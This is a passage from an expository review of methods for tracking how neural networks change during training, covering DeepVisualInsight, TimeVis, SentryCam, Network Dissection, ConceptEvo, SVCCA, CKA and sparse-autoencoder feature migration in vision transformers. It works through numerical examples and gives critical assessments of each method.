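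The paper's other main example concerns adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training set to make a network more robust. Over three iterations on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the misleading images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The map follows one test image of a cat and its ten nearest misleading images, which are labelled "dog". Training pulled those ten images into the dog region, and the test image moved there with them.

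The accuracy figures show a trade-off, and the map suggests how it arose for one image. Dots that move together don't establish a cause, though Yang and colleagues describe the tool as showing "spatio-temporal causality". A direct test would have been to retrain without those ten images and check whether the cat stayed in its region.

The map also doesn't show which pixels determine an image's position. Yang and colleagues suggest using it for an overview and then examining single images with an attribution method. The map might still help detect proxy features, because the encoder can place images that were not in its training set. If probe images of tanks in sunshine landed among the sunny forests, that would suggest the classifier was relying on the weather.

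### Whether the continuity loss hides real jumps

In the Grand Tour article, a network appeared to learn the digits 1 and 7 almost discontinuously, after epochs 14 and 21 respectively. A loss that keeps each map close to the previous one could smooth away such abrupt changes. To counter this, DeepVisualInsight multiplies the penalty by the neighbour overlap, so it weakens when images change neighbours.

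This reply is only partly convincing, because the formula uses a single average for all images. If 95% of the images keep all their neighbours and 5% lose all of theirs, the average overlap is 0.95 and the penalty stays almost at full strength. The overlap can also stay high when a whole class moves together. Most of the nearest neighbours of a handwritten 1 are probably other 1s, so each 1 could keep all 15 neighbours while the whole class crosses a border.

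However, the penalty applies to the autoencoder's weights, not to the dots' positions. Even a frozen encoder would usually move a dot if the image's representation changed a lot. The continuity loss therefore still allows jumps, but it makes the encoder slower to adapt when representations move into places that earlier autoencoders never had to separate.

Later in 2022, Yang, Lin and colleagues, largely the same group, reported in *Temporality Spatialization* that the maps can both hide real movement and show false movement. When most images stand still, the continuity loss can freeze the few that do change. They also found false movement at epochs 97 to 100 of a CIFAR-10 run, when the loss and accuracy had settled. One dot moved back and forth although its representation and neighbours stayed the same. At epoch 100 a new "bird" region appeared near the cats, although the bird images in it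 had come no closer to the cats in the full representation. They attribute the false movement to randomness in retraining the autoencoder at every epoch.

Anyone who sees a striking jump on such a map should therefore check it against the 512-number representations and the network's predictions before treating it as an event in training.

### TimeVis and later tools

To fix these errors, the group built TimeVis, which trains a single autoencoder on the representations from all epochs. TimeVis links each image to its nearest neighbours at the same epoch and to its own most similar versions at other epochs. If an image's representation jumps, few links connect the versions before and after, so its dot can move more freely. To save time, TimeVis uses a representative subset of the images.

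For 160 epochs of CIFAR-10, TimeVis took 4,035 seconds in total (a little over an hour), while DeepVisualInsight took 50,212 seconds (about 14 hours). TimeVis better preserved which epochs of an image resembled each other, especially late in training, but DeepVisualInsight kept distances to the borders better. On the older continuity score, where lower is better, TimeVis did slightly better on the CIFAR-10 training images (−0.268 against −0.240) but worse on the Fashion-MNIST ones (−0.162 against −0.318).

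These figures also cast doubt on the first comparison. The original paper reported a CIFAR-10 score of −0.463 for DeepVisualInsight, which differs by 0.22 from the same group's later measurement. Different settings may explain part of that change, but it still makes the original lead of 0.010 over UMAP meaningless.

TimeVis can only run after training ends, and it relies on distances between representations from different epochs, which Yang and Dong argue are not meaningful. For example, if all 512 numbers in each representation doubled and the output layer's weights halved, the predictions would stay the same, but every representation would be far from its earlier version. Their tool, SentryCam, links representations across epochs using cosine similarity, which is unaffected by a change of scale. It builds each map while training continues and compares the current epoch with selected earlier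 ones, at intervals that keep doubling.

In their test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a training epoch took about 11 seconds, while a SentryCam map took 66 seconds and a DeepVisualInsight map took 113. DeepVisualInsight has to build its maps in order, so its backlog grew until the last map arrived more than six hours after its checkpoint. SentryCam lagged by a few epochs, so an engineer could use it, but not DeepVisualInsight, to stop a bad run early.

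Yang and Dong also tried larger problems, including Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. DeepVisualInsight generally did worse than the newer tools at showing movement over time. With a ResNet-50 on Food-101, it had a better continuity score than SentryCam, but its map had collapsed into one long, thin cluster that showed almost nothing about the classes. A good continuity score therefore doesn't guarantee a readable map. Xianglin Yang is first author on all three papers, and the results in each favour the tool it introduces, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

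Even with an accurate animation, the user has to watch tens of thousands of dots over hundreds of frames. *DeepDebugger* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) added a system that recommends images with unusual movements or predictions and adapts to the user's feedback. In a study with 16 participants and two debugging tasks, the recommendations reduced the time taken by 18.1% or improved performance by 20.3%. It is unclear how much the animation itself contributed, since a sorted list of images whose predictions changed late in training might help in much the same way.

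## ConceptEvo and Network Dissection: how single units change

A moving map can show that a photograph of a cat has crossed into the dog region, but not which units now respond to it differently. Two other methods describe each unit separately. Network Dissection gives a unit a name from a fixed list, such as "car", and ConceptEvo places the unit on a map near others that respond to the same photographs. Researchers have applied both methods to checkpoints saved throughout training.

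### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested units on Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts. These include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, while texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture. The method checks how well each unit outlines each concept:

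1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled regions, and divide by the number that lie in either. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

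Suppose a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels, the regions labelled "car" cover 200,000, and the two overlap by 20,000. The IoU for "car" is 20,000 / 230,000, or 0.087. If the regions labelled "road" cover 900,000 pixels and 25,000 of those lie in the masks, the IoU for "road" is 25,000 / 925,000, or 0.027. The masks cover more road pixels than car pixels, but they leave nearly all of the road uncovered.

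Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, so this one is a car detector. A score this low can still indicate a detector because the masks are small by design. If cars covered 5% of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% could score at most 0.1, even if it lay entirely on cars.

In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, people who looked at each unit's most activating image patches accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few names for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label gets a low score even if it responds consistently.

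Bau and colleagues also tested whether naming single units makes sense. They replaced the 256 units in the fifth layer with random mixtures of those units. For example, two units with activations *a* and *b* might become 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* and 0.8*b* − 0.6*a*. The mixtures contain the same information, and a later layer could undo them, but the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to align concepts with single units, at least in this network.

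### When detectors appear

To analyse training, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet that learned to recognise 205 kinds of places. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 iterations, or roughly one epoch (256 images per batch, 2.4 million photographs in total). They found no evidence that units switched from detecting one category of concept to another, for example from textures to objects.

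The evidence for that negative finding is limited. If five texture detectors become object detectors while five unlabelled units become texture detectors, the number of texture detectors stays the same. A unit that responded weakly to stripes before becoming a car detector would have started without a label, because its score was below the cut-off. The checkpoints also came from a single training run. Three more networks with different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, but Bau and colleagues compared only the finished networks.

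*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study and followed six units individually. One already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Two others first detected roads and later cars and airplanes. Roads, cars and airplanes are all objects, so these changes fit the earlier finding. The changes may also be smaller than the labels suggest, because a label can switch when two scores are nearly equal, as can the strongest photograph in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures.

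When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept and 117 changed to a new one. The old and new concepts usually looked alike, with similar shapes in 47 of the 117 pairs, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and during retraining its best label was first "white" and then "crystalline". Units can therefore respond to a colour and then a texture before they detect a new concept, at least when they start from weights trained for another task.

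### How ConceptEvo places a unit on a map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, did without a list of concepts. Their tool, ConceptEvo, characterises a unit by the photographs that activate it most. It works in five steps:

1. For each unit, find the ten images that produce its highest activations, out of about 120,000 from ImageNet.
2. Take a fully trained network, the base model, and give each of its units a vector of 30 numbers. Adjust the vectors until units that share images are close together.
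3. Give each image a vector too, chosen so that the average over a unit's ten images is close to the unit's own vector.
4. For a unit from any other checkpoint or network, average the vectors of its ten images.
5. Reduce all the unit vectors to two coordinates with UMAP and draw them as dots.

The second step needs pairs of units. If an image is in the top ten of units A, B and C, ConceptEvo shuffles the three and pairs neighbours, for example B with A and A with C. It repeats the shuffling, so units that share more images form more pairs. For each pair with vectors u and v, it then lowers the loss

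−ln σ(u · v), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A dot product of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a dot product of −1 gives 1.31. To keep all the vectors from converging, ConceptEvo also compares each unit with three randomly chosen ones. The loss for these pairs is −ln(1 − σ(u · v)), which gives 2.13 and 0.31 for the same dot products. The method comes from word2vec, which places words near each other if they occur together.

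Some images are not in the top ten of any base-model unit. ConceptEvo places these images by checking which other images strongly activate the same units. It uses these images only if none of a unit's ten images has a vector from the third step.

Because every unit's position comes from the same image vectors, the maps can't flip or rotate between checkpoints as separately fitted maps can. Units that responded to cars stayed at the bottom of VGG16's map at epochs 2, 5 and 207. When Park and colleagues fitted an older method separately to each epoch, the same group flipped and shifted. Averaging also reduces the jumps seen in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, since replacing one of the ten images moves the unit's vector by only a tenth of the distance between the old and new images' vectors.

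Placing a new checkpoint on the map takes less than an hour on one graphics card. Training ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, for one epoch took 1.56 hours on the same card, so an engineer could follow the map during training.

### Which changes matter to a class

A unit can move across the map without affecting the network's answers. To find the changes that matter to a class, Park and colleagues use a directional derivative, the rate at which the class logit changes as the layer's activations move in a given direction:

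S = ∇h(Z) · ΔZ

Z is the layer's activations for one image at the earlier checkpoint, and h maps them to the class logit through the rest of the network. ΔZ is the change in one unit's feature map between the two checkpoints, with zeros for all other units. If the unit's activations at two positions go from (1, 0) to (3, 1), the change is (2, 1). If the derivatives of h at those positions are 0.5 and −0.2, S is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, so to first order the change raises the class logit. The importance score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

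In VGG16, one unit's strongest images changed from orange circles to hands, and this change scored 0.92 for the class "bow tie". Other units that changed towards necks and faces were also important for that class. Park and colleagues then found that over 70% of ImageNet's bow tie photographs showed a person wearing one. Hands and faces are thus a proxy feature for bow ties, which the researchers found by using the ranking and which no one had suspected.

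The score uses only the sign of S, so a change that raises the logit by 0.001 for 95% of the images ranks above one that raises it by 2 for 80%. The score also uses derivatives from the earlier checkpoint, although the later layers keep changing during the interval, which for VGG16 in one case ran from epoch 21 to epoch 207.

Park and colleagues tested the ranking by undoing the changes. They divided each layer's units into four equal groups by importance for a class. At the later checkpoint, they replaced one group's feature maps with those from the earlier checkpoint and measured accuracy for that class. They did this for 100 classes in VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt. Accuracy fell more when they reverted more important changes, and reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised it. Reverting a random quarter had an effect on accuracy between those of the second and third groups.

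Some of the loss could come from feeding later layers a mixture of old and new feature maps, but that applies to the random quarter too. The test therefore supports the ranking of large groups of units, but it doesn't show that a single unit's score, such as the 0.92, is accurate.

### Do the groups make sense to people?

Park and colleagues recruited 260 people online to check whether neighbouring units on the map respond to similar things. Each task showed six units, with nine image patches for each. Five of the units came from one cluster on the map, and the sixth was an intruder chosen at random. Participants didn't know there might be an intruder. They selected the units that seemed to belong together and described what those units had in common.

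The result is an AUC (area under the curve), roughly the probability that participants favour a true group member over an intruder, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 for groups within the base model and 0.86 for groups drawn from different networks and epochs. Descriptions were also more similar within groups than between them. The average similarity was 0.38 to 0.40 for ConceptEvo's groups and 0.455 for groups the researchers picked by hand, compared with 0.28 across all descriptions.

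The small drop from 0.90 to 0.86 is good evidence that positions mean much the same at different checkpoints. The task was fairly easy, though, since a random unit seldom resembles five units that all respond to dogs. Participants also judged each unit by its strongest responses, which ConceptEvo had used to form the groups, so they could not tell whether the units differed in their weaker responses.

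### High learning rates and overfitting

Park and colleagues measure concept diversity, the variety of things a network's units respond to, by how widely the units spread across the two-dimensional map. They calculate this spread as differential entropy, averaged over the two coordinates. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the width adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the diversity. The table gives the diversity at several epochs.

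| Network and learning rate | Diversity | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, normal | 1.10, 1.90, 2.06, 2.09 | 0, 5, 21, 207 |
| VGG16, 5 times normal | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 | 3, 12, 13, 14 |
| ConvNeXt, 5 times normal | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 | 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| InceptionV3, 33 times normal | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 | 4, 70, 71, 100 |

With the higher learning rate, VGG16 collapsed. Its diversity fell from 1.89 to −1.80, which means the units spread over about a fortieth of their earlier width. Almost all the units in the last convolutional layer responded most to the backgrounds of photographs, and 40 more epochs did not restore the diversity. InceptionV3's accuracy also crashed at epoch 70, but its diversity fell much less, and its accuracy and diversity both recovered.

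Park and colleagues suggest that engineers should stop a run whose diversity is severely damaged, while a run that keeps many concepts may recover. A simple cut-off doesn't fit their results, because they count ConvNeXt's diversity as severely damaged at 1.52, yet InceptionV3 recovered from 1.32.

Each row of the table describes one training run, so the evidence consists of one collapse, one milder decline and one recovery, each in a different architecture. A second VGG16 run with the same learning rate might have recovered. The researchers repeated the reverting test five times, but on the same networks with new samples of images.

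Units that output zero for every image could also produce a collapse like VGG16's. All images would tie for such a unit's top ten, and the program may keep the first ten it reads. These units would then all land on the same point. Park and colleagues report that the units they examined responded strongly to backgrounds, which is evidence against this explanation for those units. Counting the units that output only zeros would settle whether they caused the collapse.

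*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) provides some independent support. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to match each unit's activations with words, then places the unit at a weighted average of the words' vectors. It measures diversity by the average distance from each concept on a list to the nearest unit, so a lower number means more diversity. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places at a constant high learning rate reached only 3% accuracy and a distance of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for a normal run. In another experiment, normally trained networks averaged 0.39 with a spread of 0.007, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Unlike VGG16, which lost diversity it already had, the failed run never gained much.

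In all these runs, the accuracy curve alone would have shown that training was failing. The maps also show what the units responded to when it failed.

Park and colleagues also report that concepts evolve more slowly in overfitted networks. They caused overfitting by removing dropout from VGG16 and removing weight decay, which discourages large weights, from ConvNeXt. They measured how far the average unit moved while training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75%. In VGG16, units in the overfitted network moved 7% less in the first interval and 39% less in the second. In ConvNeXt, the differences were only 1% and 5%. Because there was only one overfitted run per architecture, the ConvNeXt result could easily be due to chance.

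"Slower" is also misleading for the VGG16 result, because it refers to movement per gain in accuracy, not per epoch. The normal VGG16 took 186 epochs (21 to 207) to go from 50% to 75% accuracy. The overfitted one had reached 99% by epoch 30, so it covered the same interval in fewer than 30 epochs. Its units moved 61% as far in less than a sixth as many epochs, which is more than three times as fast per epoch. It is more accurate to say that the overfitted network gained accuracy on its training images with less change in what its units responded to, as one would expect if it was memorising them.

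### What a finished map and ten images leave out

ConceptEvo describes early units in a space built from a finished network, where images are close together if they activate the same finished units. An untrained unit may respond to an accidental pattern that the finished network ignores, so its ten images are scattered across the space almost at random. Averages of ten random vectors vary only about 32% (1/√10) as much as the individual vectors, so early units crowd together near the centre. Ten images of one concept have similar vectors, so their average can lie far from the centre.

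This effect alone could raise the diversity score by ln √10, or about 1.15. In the normal VGG16 run, the score rose by 0.99. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because UMAP distorts distances, but part of the rise may only mean that the units came to resemble those of a finished network. The effect doesn't explain VGG16's collapse, in which the score fell far below its value at epoch 0. Repeating the analysis with an early checkpoint as the base model would show how much the choice of base model matters.

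A position near the centre is ambiguous for another reason. Park and colleagues expect a unit that responds to both dogs and cars to lie between the two groups, but a unit with no consistent response might lie there too. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that single units are often entangled, and instead follow features that sparse autoencoders extract from whole representations.

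The ten images are also less than 0.01% of the 120,000 that ConceptEvo searches. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network. Images that activate the unit less strongly are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. This objection applies to Network Dissection too, since its masks contain only the top 0.5% of activations.

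A measure that uses all the images can reveal changes that the top ten hide. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, compared each unit's average activation for its favourite class with its average for the other classes:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

If a unit's activation averages 6 for dogs and 0.5 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.85. If the average for everything else later rises to 3, its selectivity falls to 0.33. The ten images that activate it most could still be the same dog images, and then the unit would not move on ConceptEvo's map.

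Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over three to five epochs in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. Averaged over ten networks with different starting weights, switching off the most selective units in the early and intermediate layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later. The early selectivity was useful, since the network learned less well when the researchers suppressed selectivity from the start, but suppressing it from epoch 5 made little difference.

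### Do units pass from textures to objects?

Bau and colleagues saw no movement between categories, but Park and colleagues give examples that look like it. One unit in InceptionV3 responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye and finally to heads with a dark eye. Park and colleagues found this example among the changes that mattered most to the class "goldfinch", so it may not be typical.

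Khan and colleagues also describe a progression from simple to complex. After one epoch, the units in the last group of layers of their ResNet-18 responded to lines, patterns and textures, and detectors for objects and scenes appeared only later. The units spread out early in training and then mostly stayed near their final concepts. Two of the three units they tracked individually hardly moved during the last 30 of 40 epochs.

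The timing is roughly consistent with Bau and colleagues' figure of 10,000 iterations for the first object detectors. Khan and colleagues used 365,000 images in batches of 256, so their first checkpoint came after about 1,400 iterations and the next one they show came after almost 16,000, on either side of that figure. The comparison is only rough because the architectures differ.

The two groups' findings still differ on what the units did before they detected objects. Khan and colleagues repeated their analysis with Network Dissection's scores and saw nearly the same paths for two of the three units. The third ended up with the label "amphitheatre" instead of a texture. The choice of score therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, but the cut-off might. Khan and colleagues' map gives every unit a position, however weak its best match, while Bau and colleagues ignore any unit that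 scores below 0.04. For example, a unit might score 0.02 for a texture early on and 0.10 for airplanes later. On the map it would move from texture to object, but Bau and colleagues would count it only once it had become an object detector.

If that is right, the two accounts are compatible, because many units start with a vague preference for simple patterns but few are good texture detectors before they become object detectors. Scoring every unit without a cut-off, at closely spaced checkpoints in several training runs, would test this.

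### Changing features in Sparse CLIP

Features can also change their meaning in networks that don't learn from class labels. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP on 2.2 billion captioned pictures. CLIP gives each picture and each caption a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Qin and colleagues enlarged this vector to 55,296 numbers, applied ReLU to it and treated each number as a feature. In the two large models they trained, fewer than 1% of the numbers were above zero for a typical input. Their image network is a vision transformer, so these features are not convolutional units.

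Words and pictures activate the same features, so Qin and colleagues could name a feature by finding which of 98,619 words activated it most. They compared the words and images that activated each feature most strongly at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One feature first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. Another responded first to "goatee", then to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham", and a third went from responding to footballers in general to responding to Lionel Messi.

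The dog rose and Messi features became more specific, much like the units in ConceptEvo's examples. The change from Gosling to Beckham is harder to describe that way, since one is an actor and the other an unrelated footballer. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes come from new knowledge or from noise. They also rely on the words and images that draw the strongest responses, so the feature may have responded to both men throughout, with only their ranking changing.

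## Which layers settle first

In Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of a convolutional network at eight points in training, the lower layers appeared to settle within a few epochs and the upper layers much later. Järve and colleagues found nearly the opposite in vision transformers, where the deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly. The two studies also used different measurements, so the contrast may not be due to architecture alone.

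### Comparing two versions of a layer

One way to tell whether a layer has settled is to compare its activations now with its activations at the end of training. Comparing them unit by unit can mislead, because training may mix the information in two units differently without losing any of it. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a measure that ignores such mixing. Its full name is singular vector canonical correlation analysis. They run the same images through both versions of the layer and list each unit's activations, one entry per image. The calculation then has three steps:

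1. For each version separately, singular value decomposition finds the combinations of units, called directions, along which the activations vary most. Raghu and colleagues keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance and drop the rest as mostly noise.
2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in one version and the direction in the other that correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
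3. The score is the average of these correlations.

Suppose a layer has two units and the test set has four images. After subtracting each unit's average, unit A has the activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and unit B has (1, −1, 1, −1). At a later checkpoint, the first unit has A + B = (2, 0, 0, −2) and the second has A − B = (0, 2, −2, 0). Neither unit's later activations have a correlation above 0.71 with either unit's earlier activations. But half the sum of the later activations is A, and half their difference is B, so CCA finds two perfect correlations and the score is 1.

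If the first unit had stayed the same and the second had changed to (1.4, −1.4, −0.2, 0.2), the second correlation would be 0.6 and the score would be 0.8.

The first step matters because correlation does not depend on how much a unit varies. A third unit that varied by only ±0.05 would account for about 0.1% of the variance, but CCA alone would give it as much weight as A or B.

A convolutional unit has many activations per image. To compare a layer with itself at another checkpoint, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as a separate entry, so a first-layer unit in Tiny VGG would have 3,844 entries per image. To compare two different layers, whose positions don't correspond, they treat each position of each feature map as a separate unit. Tiny VGG's first layer would then have 38,440 units. They use a Fourier transform to break this calculation into small blocks.

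### From the bottom up, with an exception at the top

Raghu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at several points during training with every layer of the fully trained network, and found that the layers broadly reached their final form in order, starting with those nearest the input. This result agrees with Zeiler and Fergus's pictures and doesn't depend on which photograph activates a unit most.

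The very top layers were an exception to this order, possibly because their targets, the labels, never change. Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, its logits must resemble the final ones to some extent, even if the layers beneath are still changing.

Raghu and colleagues used the result to design Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, at evenly spaced times. In a four-layer network trained for 100 epochs, the first layer would stop after 25 epochs, the second after 50 and the third after 75, while the last would train throughout. The four layers would receive a total of 250 epochs of updates instead of 400, and the backward pass could end at the lowest layer still learning. For the ResNet, they froze whole blocks in the same way. The method saved computation on both networks and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

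Freeze Training shows that the lower layers do not need late updates. It is weaker evidence that they would have stopped changing on their own, or that the lower layers are special. Some layers may tolerate early freezing because the network barely depends on their training, as Zhang and colleagues' tests with reset ResNet blocks suggest. Freezing layers from the top down would help separate these explanations.

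The score is also biased towards the lowest layer. Before ReLU, a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image mixes 27 numbers into one. If a layer has at least 27 linearly independent filters, their outputs can be combined to recover all 27 numbers, whether the filters are random or trained. CCA ignores how the filters mix these numbers, so it would score the untrained and finished layers as a perfect match. ReLU and the 99% cut-off weaken this effect but don't necessarily remove it. A first layer can therefore score high early without having learned quickly, because by this measure it started close to its final form.

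### CKA, and the limits of both measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, compares how two versions of a layer relate the images to each other. For each version, a researcher makes a table with the similarity between the representations of every pair of images. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and runs from 0 to 1, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, the simplest form is

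CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the activations or scaling them all equally doesn't affect CKA. Unlike SVCCA, however, it does respond to other reversible linear changes, such as stretching one direction (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) makes the same comparison).

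The table applies both measures to the two-unit layer.

| Change between checkpoints | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The units become A + B and A − B | 1 | 1 |
| Unit A's activations triple | 1 | 0.78 |
| Unit B changes to a pattern that correlates 0.6 with the old one | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Unit B changes to an unrelated pattern, while unit A varies five times as much as B throughout | 0.5 | 0.998 |

In the last row, half of what the layer represents has changed, but the CKA score barely changes. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA depends on the singular values of both representations, which measure how much the activations vary along each direction. The directions with the most variation therefore dominate the score. SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, so its score depends heavily on the cut-off for keeping them. If unit A's standard deviation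 were ten times unit B's, B would hold just under 1% of the variance. SVCCA's first step would drop B, and the score would jump from 0.5 to 1.

Too few images can also produce a false match. With four images and three independent units, CCA always gives a score of 1, because the units' centred activations can be combined to make any centred pattern over four images.

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can be overly sensitive to differences in architecture and may underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. In the 2019 study of recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture. Järve and colleagues point out that neither score shows which features two layers share. Two layers can encode different features despite high CKA, or related features despite low CKA.

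### Following features through a transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches instead of sliding filters over it, and turns each patch into a vector. In every layer, a step called attention gives each vector a weighted average of information from all the vectors, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of a picture this way, which a 3 by 3 filter can't do. A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. Attention and this network each add their result to their input, as a ResNet block does.

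Järve and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each as a vector of 192 numbers. An extra vector, the CLS token, starts out the same for every picture and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. The network usually classifies the picture from this vector. The study followed features only in the CLS token.

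The network, trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, reached 72.55% accuracy. A second network reached 86.37% on Mixed 10, a balanced dataset with 77,060 training images from ImageNet, grouped into broader classes.

Each of the 192 numbers may contribute to several features, so Järve and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Like the autoencoder in DeepVisualInsight, a sparse autoencoder learns to encode a vector and then reconstruct it, but it expands the vector instead of shrinking it. Here it turns 192 numbers into 960, of which only about 32 are above zero for an average picture. This pushes each of the 960 numbers towards representing one recurring pattern. Järve and colleagues treat these numbers as candidate features and stress that a person can't always recognise what they stand for.

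The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer at each sampled checkpoint. For the ImageNet network, they trained these autoencoders on 100,000 training pictures, then recorded how strongly each feature responded to the 50,000 validation pictures. This let them look for the same feature in other layers and at other epochs.

One of their examples is a feature in layer 8 at epoch 1 that responds to tube-like objects. To look for it in layer 5 at epoch 40, say, they would apply two tests:

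- They run layer 5's vectors through the autoencoder from layer 8 and check whether the feature ranks the pictures in a similar order.
- They compare the feature with every feature found by layer 5's own autoencoder and take the best match.

Both tests use Spearman's rank correlation, and the score is the higher of the two results. The first test can miss a feature that the network now encodes differently, and the second can miss one that the other autoencoder failed to find.

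Repeating this for all layers and sampled epochs maps where and when each feature is detectable. Järve and colleagues started from features at every epoch up to 100, every tenth epoch from 100 to 280, and every epoch after 280. They compared each starting point with every nearby epoch and with every tenth epoch further away.

### Migration towards the input

A feature migrates if it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer during training. Järve and colleagues keep only the layers where the feature scores above half of its best score in the other layers. At each epoch, they calculate the feature's centre, a weighted average of the remaining layers. If the feature scores 0.6 in layer 6 and 0.5 in layer 7, its centre is about 6.5. If it later has the same scores in layers 3 and 4, its centre is about 3.5 and it has drifted by −3 layers. They count a feature as migrating if it drifts by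 more than one layer and isn't spread widely across the network.

Features migrated mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. At most 4% of the features from any starting point moved deeper. Where migration was strongest, the average drift was about 2.5 layers towards the input. Migration mainly affected features from the early layers on ImageNet and from later layers on Mixed 10.

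A feature counts as stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and has at least 70% of its weighted activity within one layer of its main position. The share of stable features rose first in the deeper layers, then in the earlier layers, which never became as stable.

The features also became more specific to single classes. In a sample that Järve and colleagues classified, 70 of 825 features (8%) from epoch 1 responded mainly to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) from epoch 300.

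Some of the apparent migration may come from features disappearing from deeper layers rather than moving. If a feature is detectable in layers 3 to 7 early in training and only in layers 3 and 4 later, its centre falls from about 5 to 3.5. The cut-off is also relative to the feature's best match anywhere else. If that match scores only 0.2, the feature counts as present wherever it scores above 0.1.

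The choice of the CLS token matters too. In the first layers, it can have collected only a little information from the picture, while the patch vectors may already contain edges and colours. Its features there could be unstable even if the patch features had settled. Järve and colleagues say that the patch vectors need a separate study.

The training recipe may also have affected the order. It used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75, which usually means each layer's learning rate is three quarters of that of the layer above it. The first of 12 layers would then have about 4% of the last layer's learning rate, which could delay the early layers regardless of the architecture. Järve and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Retraining the network with one learning rate for all layers would test it.

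They acknowledge that they need to repeat the work with other random seeds, for both the autoencoders and the networks. The ImageNet analysis took about 192 hours on one graphics card, so repeating it takes a lot of computing time.

### Circles among convolutional filters

The order can also depend on the dataset. In 2019, Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson reported that the filters of trained convolutional networks organise around circles. Edge filters show why this might happen. As the edge gradually rotates, the filter passes through vertical, diagonal and horizontal versions and returns to where it started. Such 3 by 3 filters form a loop when treated as points in a nine-dimensional space.

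Researchers tested when these loops appear in 100 networks trained on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers. Every 100 iterations, they pooled each layer's filter slices across all the networks and kept those in the densest regions. They then used persistent homology, which connects points at gradually increasing distances and records when each loop forms and when it fills in. A loop that lasts over a wide range of distances is less likely to be due to chance.

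To summarise the result, they discarded the shortest-lived loops, divided each remaining lifetime by the total of those remaining, and calculated the entropy of the resulting values. The entropy is 0 for one loop, 0.69 for two loops with equal lifetimes and 3.47 for 32. A fall in entropy means that a few loops have come to dominate.

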